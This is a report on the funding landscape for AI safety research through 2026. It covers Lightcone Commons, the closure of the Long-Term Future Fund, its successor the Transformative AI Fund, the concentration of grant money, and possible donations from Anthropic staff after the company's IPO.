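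At Lightcone Commons, funders, evaluators and people with direct-grant budgets can read an application, and they may show it to outsiders whose advice they want. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* tells applicants with highly sensitive information to have evaluators contact them for it directly. Funders decide whether to publish their grants, so the public may see less of the reasoning than at Manifund.

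The platform charges 3% on top of each grant. Evaluators receive another 2% of the money granted on their recommendations, whether or not the projects succeed.

### Who paid for the first round

Habryka published a tentative list of funders at the launch.

| Funder | Expected in the first round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
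| Anonymous donor | at least $3 million |
| Second anonymous donor | at least $2 million |
| LTFF, which was about to close | about $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) | about $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

These amounts total about $24.3 million, near the top of the $15 million to $25 million that Habryka expected the round to distribute. Tallinn and Moskovitz account for 62% of it. Without Moskovitz, the other six funders would have put up about $9.3 million, not quite enough to meet Tallinn's condition. So although the round had eight funders, it could have lost Tallinn's money too if Moskovitz had dropped out.

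Tallinn was also the main funder of Lightspeed, and the only funder named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. These rounds have widened the group of people who choose grants more than the group who pay for them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI, in which case a crash in AI companies' value would reduce the wealth of the two largest contributors at once.

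The people who decide which projects to fund also overlap. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and signed up as evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh also signed up as an evaluator while leading both LTFF and the ARM Fund. Habryka, who runs the platform, is an evaluator too. Funders may bring their own evaluators, which could broaden the group, but anyone else needs Habryka's invitation to become one.

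Habryka had promised recommendations by about 23 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons' home page, *The commons without the tragedy*, announced that the first round's grants had been settled and linked to a report on them. Funders have two months to send the money after committing to their final lists, and Habryka bars any who miss that deadline from future rounds. The platform was also taking applications through the Epistemics Fund, which the non-profit Ought sponsors, and entering them in its standard round.

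Some people worried that the field was repeating its mistakes from the FTX years. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) described on 23 November a sense of being back in "a period of freewheeling regranting much like 2022", and asked how Lightcone Commons could make it go better. Young wanted a way to report bad behaviour, but did not know how to stop this from discouraging people from speaking or acting freely. Chen suggested an "AI safety court" to judge allegations for the field's organisations. No participant in Lightcone Commons can veto another's grant, so one evaluator's warning helps only the funders who choose to heed it.

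## The argument for many funders and the closure of the fund, 2024 to 2026

The people behind Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all wanted more than one group choosing AI safety grants. Zhang defended that view in 2023, and again in December 2024 when asking for donations to LTFF. The argument has four premises:

1. Large funders overlook or turn down some good small projects.
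2. A separate small funder can tell which ones are good.
3. Its money adds to the total and does not just replace a large funder's.
4. People criticise a funder or an AI company more freely when someone else could pay them.

The case for small grants depends on all of the first three. The fourth could justify a separate funder even if it chose grants no better than Open Philanthropy did, because a researcher who falls out with one funder needs somewhere else to apply.

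### What large funders miss

Zhang's main evidence in 2024 was that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants still tended to be far larger than one person needs for six months of research. In a typical cohort at MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, more than two-thirds of participants applied to LTFF, and many of their applications were competitive. Zhang added that LTFF worried less than most funders about bad publicity and could take up areas that Open Philanthropy had dropped. Zhang thought this would take well over $1 million a year, since that amount pays about ten people.

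Hazell (2026), a former employee of the large funder, later confirmed part of this in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. During Hazell's two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI policy team, proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund regularly waited too long or failed because nobody had time to assess them properly. Hazell roughly estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time posts worldwide are devoted to investigating AI safety grants. On this account, the field lacks assessors more than money, so a small fund helps mainly by involving capable people who would not otherwise be assessing grants.

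But large funders do find some small projects. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, when it was a side project of some students. A commenter on Zhang's 2024 post suggested that LTFF should leave most career grants to Open Philanthropy and focus on what Open Philanthropy would not fund.

### Projects that others have already rejected

A small funder that finds an unfunded project may be wrong to assume that others missed it. Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, warned new donors that if a fairly well-known project has no money, there is a decent chance that other grantmakers have examined it and rejected it, often for reasons they cannot publish. The result is *adverse selection*, meaning that the projects still looking for money are worse, on average, than they appear.

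Zhang gave anonymised examples. An academic proposed a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was common there. Another applicant had produced nothing with an earlier grant and never explained why. Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident LTFF would do so, only more slowly. The manager checked and found that LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

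LTFF's own caution could also be mistaken. Zhang once began investigating a few worrying signs in an applicant's history, then learned that another funder had funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later became reasonably sure that the worries were unfounded.

Funders can reduce the problem by sharing information about applications. Parikh said in the comments that LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had done this semi-systematically for about a year, although data protection made it hard for most applications. Chen had checked with LTFF or Lightspeed on only two of Manifund's first 20 or so grants. A commenter called Yellow objected that private warnings would spread one person's subjective judgement to every funder, and said it would be better for each funder to decide independently.

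Having more funders also makes it more likely that one of them will back something harmful. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project and a 60% chance of mistakenly rejecting an excellent one. With five funders who judge independently, the harmful project's chance of being funded rises from 10% to 41%, and the excellent project's from 40% to 92%.

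Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the bad projects do. Chen imagined two sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest are worth nothing, so funding them all gains 600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each, and the rest are worth nothing, so funding them all loses 1,000. Chen thought the real world was more like the first set. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, pointed out that a start-up investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can pay for someone to alienate the public or spread dangerous information. Neither had data on how often grants cause such harm.

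The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round shows that guarding against harmful grants can cause problems. The organisation running it asked nine outside groups for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. Its chief executive later admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators, and that some projects the evaluators had recommended did not go forward.

The arithmetic also holds only if funders make different mistakes. When a reader asked in August 2023 how LTFF's separation from Open Philanthropy would produce more varied views, Parikh replied that the fund would not deliberately try to disagree with Open Philanthropy. It would judge some grants differently, and Parikh would consider the mix of views when hiring managers. This was sensible, because disagreeing on purpose would be a poor way to choose grants. But five funders who hire from the same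 circle and read the same forums may provide far fewer than five independent opinions.

### Whether the money adds to the total

By 2025, LTFF's donors had less reason to fear offsetting. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025), which announced a merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), stated that Open Philanthropy no longer funded EA Funds' grants and probably would not in the foreseeable future. Open Philanthropy therefore had no such funding to cut when others gave more, though it could still pass over a project because LTFF had already funded it. It also still provided much of the money for processing grants, including the $602,000 mentioned earlier.

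LTFF's sister fund, EAIF, showed how much a small fund's needs can depend on what the large one does. In November 2024, EAIF manager hbesceli announced in *EAIF isn’t currently funding constrained* (2024) that the fund had $3.3 million available and expected to grant about $1.4 million that year. More money would not have changed its immediate decisions. One reader found it strange that EAIF did not need money while some projects in its field, such as EA Poland, did. The manager replied that many rejected projects would probably do some good, but less than the same money could do elsewhere.

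By May 2025, EAIF was short of money and had slightly raised its bar for funding. Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from some areas, and established organisations that had lost its support were applying to EAIF. One of them received $393,510. EAIF had also found some promising applicants after less than a week's work looking for them. The shift took less than six months, so a fund's statement that it has enough money may soon be out of date.

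### Freedom to criticise

The claim about criticism is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the criticisms that people kept to themselves. Zhang argued in 2024 that AI companies paid for a large share of technical safety research through their own staff, and that researchers hoping for a job at one of these companies might avoid criticising it. Many other large funders could not fully counter this, because their donors or leaders had invested in AI companies or were friends with the people who ran them.

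Having several donors offers less protection when they act together. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, whose 2023 post had helped publicise the shortage, over public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Tallinn and Moskovitz had together funded the round, and neither would pay the rest of the grant. The statements may not have concerned any donor or AI company, but Wentworth still lost the support of two of the field's largest donors through one decision.

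### The merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism

Effective Ventures, the charity that housed both EA Funds and CEA, was winding down, and the two projects decided to leave it as one organisation from July 2025. EA Funds had only two full-time employees but handled more than $10 million a year across several countries. Its leaders thought it was more likely to survive inside CEA than alone.

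The announcement admitted "some tension" between diversifying funding and a merger that could make it harder for CEA's competitors to get grants. It also admitted that grantmakers inside CEA might favour CEA's interests in ways CEA could not entirely correct. CEA promised to keep each fund's donations separate and not to spend them on its own running costs. These rules protected donors' money from being diverted but did little to protect applicants whose projects competed with CEA or criticised it.

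The move also stopped EA Funds from processing new grants in June and July 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that LTFF made 20 grants worth $1.2 million in 2025, down from between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024. The two-month pause cannot explain most of that fall. LTFF was spending little more than the $1 million that Zhang had called "arguably too small" for its broader goals.

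### Why LTFF closed

On 11 August 2026, EA Funds announced LTFF's closure and the launch of a successor (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). LTFF still had about $3.7 million, more than three times what it had granted in 2025, so it did not close for lack of money.

In the EA Funds announcement, Parikh attributed the closure mainly to changes in the field. Few others made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several funders were making many grants through programmes for technical research, policy and career changes. Parikh and the other managers also had work that seemed more valuable to them, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Parikh doubted that time to evaluate applications was the main limit on spending billions of dollars well, and thought the field's ability to notice neglected ideas and act on them quickly mattered more.

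Some of Parikh's favorite grants went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics. Parikh said these took a disproportionate amount of CEA's time and exposed it to disproportionate legal and reputational risk. Parikh had begun to limit which grants LTFF would consider, to suit CEA's operations. Parikh thought this trade-off was reasonable for CEA but did not want to make it. LTFF had separated from Open Philanthropy to become more independent, but some of its most distinctive grants still depended on how much risk CEA, its host, would accept.

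Zhang had warned in 2024 that proposed replacements for LTFF tended to fail early or do only part of its job. People had discussed closing the fund as early as January 2022, and many of the projects meant to replace it never appeared. Among later funders, the Navigation Fund, set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have materialised. The AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund appears to be winding down.

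BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, is the clearest evidence that Parikh was right about new funders. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. Of these, 1,181 were "rapid grants", which averaged about $3,000 and were decided in five days on average. BlueDot also offers up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, and in September it took over Coefficient Giving's programme for career changes. But Coefficient, the largest AI safety funder, had given BlueDot $25.6 million, more than a third of the $71 million it has raised.

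LTFF's managers decided to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million on existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to the successor. Lightcone Commons waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since Habryka had a role in both. A commenter welcomed this but said biased selection of recipients was the more important risk, because many would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

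### The Transformative AI Fund

LTFF's successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin runs full-time with Parikh as an adviser. Lundin previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, the fund takes open applications and makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, mostly for new projects. Unlike LTFF, it supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where that work involves AI. It has a new name because Parikh thought LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and did not want a new team to inherit a reputation it had not earned.

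Lundin's case for the fund starts from the expectation that a large amount of money will come from AI companies. The field has many courses and fellowships for training people but too few organisations to employ them, and a new organisation takes time to become capable of spending millions well. Founders may also choose a secure job over months of uncertain fundraising. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens, and therefore whether there is an organisation for a large foundation to expand later.

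This explains why a fund that expects money to be plentiful is asking for donations now. It differs from Hazell's emphasis on the shortage of people to assess grants, and from Parikh's doubt that more assessment would help much. All three could be partly right, since a founder with a good idea still needs someone to recognise it. But if good founders are the main limit, small grants will help only if enough capable people are holding back because they lack early money. Lundin concedes that a fund cannot create founders, and expects most grants to achieve little.

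The fund has promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026. By 1 November it had not published any grants, although EA Funds' database did not yet cover the months since the fund launched. The fund warned applicants on its application form to expect longer waits than usual. Giving What We Can, which helps people choose charities, lists the fund but has not evaluated it.

### How concentrated the money was

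The 2026 bulletin allows a rough comparison of funders. Figures are in millions of dollars, and the totals and shares are calculated from the bulletin's estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
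| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund based in Britain and Sweden | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for urgent projects | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, a German investor's programme | not given | 10 |
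| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| LTFF, then the Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** |

Coefficient's share falls in this table even though its giving more than doubles. The fall is uncertain because some rows overlap and many are guesses. For example, Coefficient's money for BlueDot can count twice, and its $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general. Much of the apparent fall also comes from two funders. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, and Longview's $200 million was a target on a web page it has since removed. If the foundation gave nothing and Longview repeated its 2025 total, Coefficient's share would be 68%.

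Moskovitz's money also appears in other rows of the table. The 2026 main round was the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first with more than one funder, and Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended.

Astralis comes closest to the independence that Zhang wanted. It has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. But it does not take unsolicited applications. Manifund lists six of the funders in the table as open to general applications. Together they expected to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient invites proposals on particular subjects, but finds most of its grants through its own research. A researcher with an unusual idea and no contacts therefore has access to much less than the total.

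There is some direct evidence that small projects still lacked funding in 2026, even though funders expected to triple their giving that year. A new initiative called grantmaking.ai, housed at Manifund, gave away $1 million in a round that closed in July. It funded 33 of 581 applications, with an average grant of about $30,000. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 of those received nothing from the round. Some may have found money elsewhere, since Lightcone Commons imports applications from the site, and a reviewer's endorsement does not prove that a project was worth funding.

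### Money from AI company staff

The expected surge in funding comes largely from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock to charity. The company's matching contributions would add about $53 billion at $95 a share. If 2.5% of the combined sum went to AI safety, that would be more than the funders in the table together expected to give in 2026.

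Nobody knows what the real percentage will be. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for the money. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, but these pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to the company's filing. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company suggested using the fund to address AI's effects on jobs and said that much of its safety research would stay in-house.

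About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the matching programme, so the money could come from more than 2,000 separate donors, a big change for a field that has relied on a handful. These donors would still share an employer and be exposed to the same share price, so a grantee whose criticism hurt Anthropic could make its own donors poorer. Some donors may welcome such criticism, but Zhang's worry about researchers keeping quiet applies to this money too. When Coefficient invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its AI policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in those companies.

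A fall in AI shares would hurt these donors too. Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another thought it might not matter much, because AI safety money would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That may be true of research on future systems, but it would not help an organisation that had hired staff because it was counting on a pledge.

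The money is also slow to arrive. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Many will put their shares into charitable accounts called donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement, so grants could take even longer.
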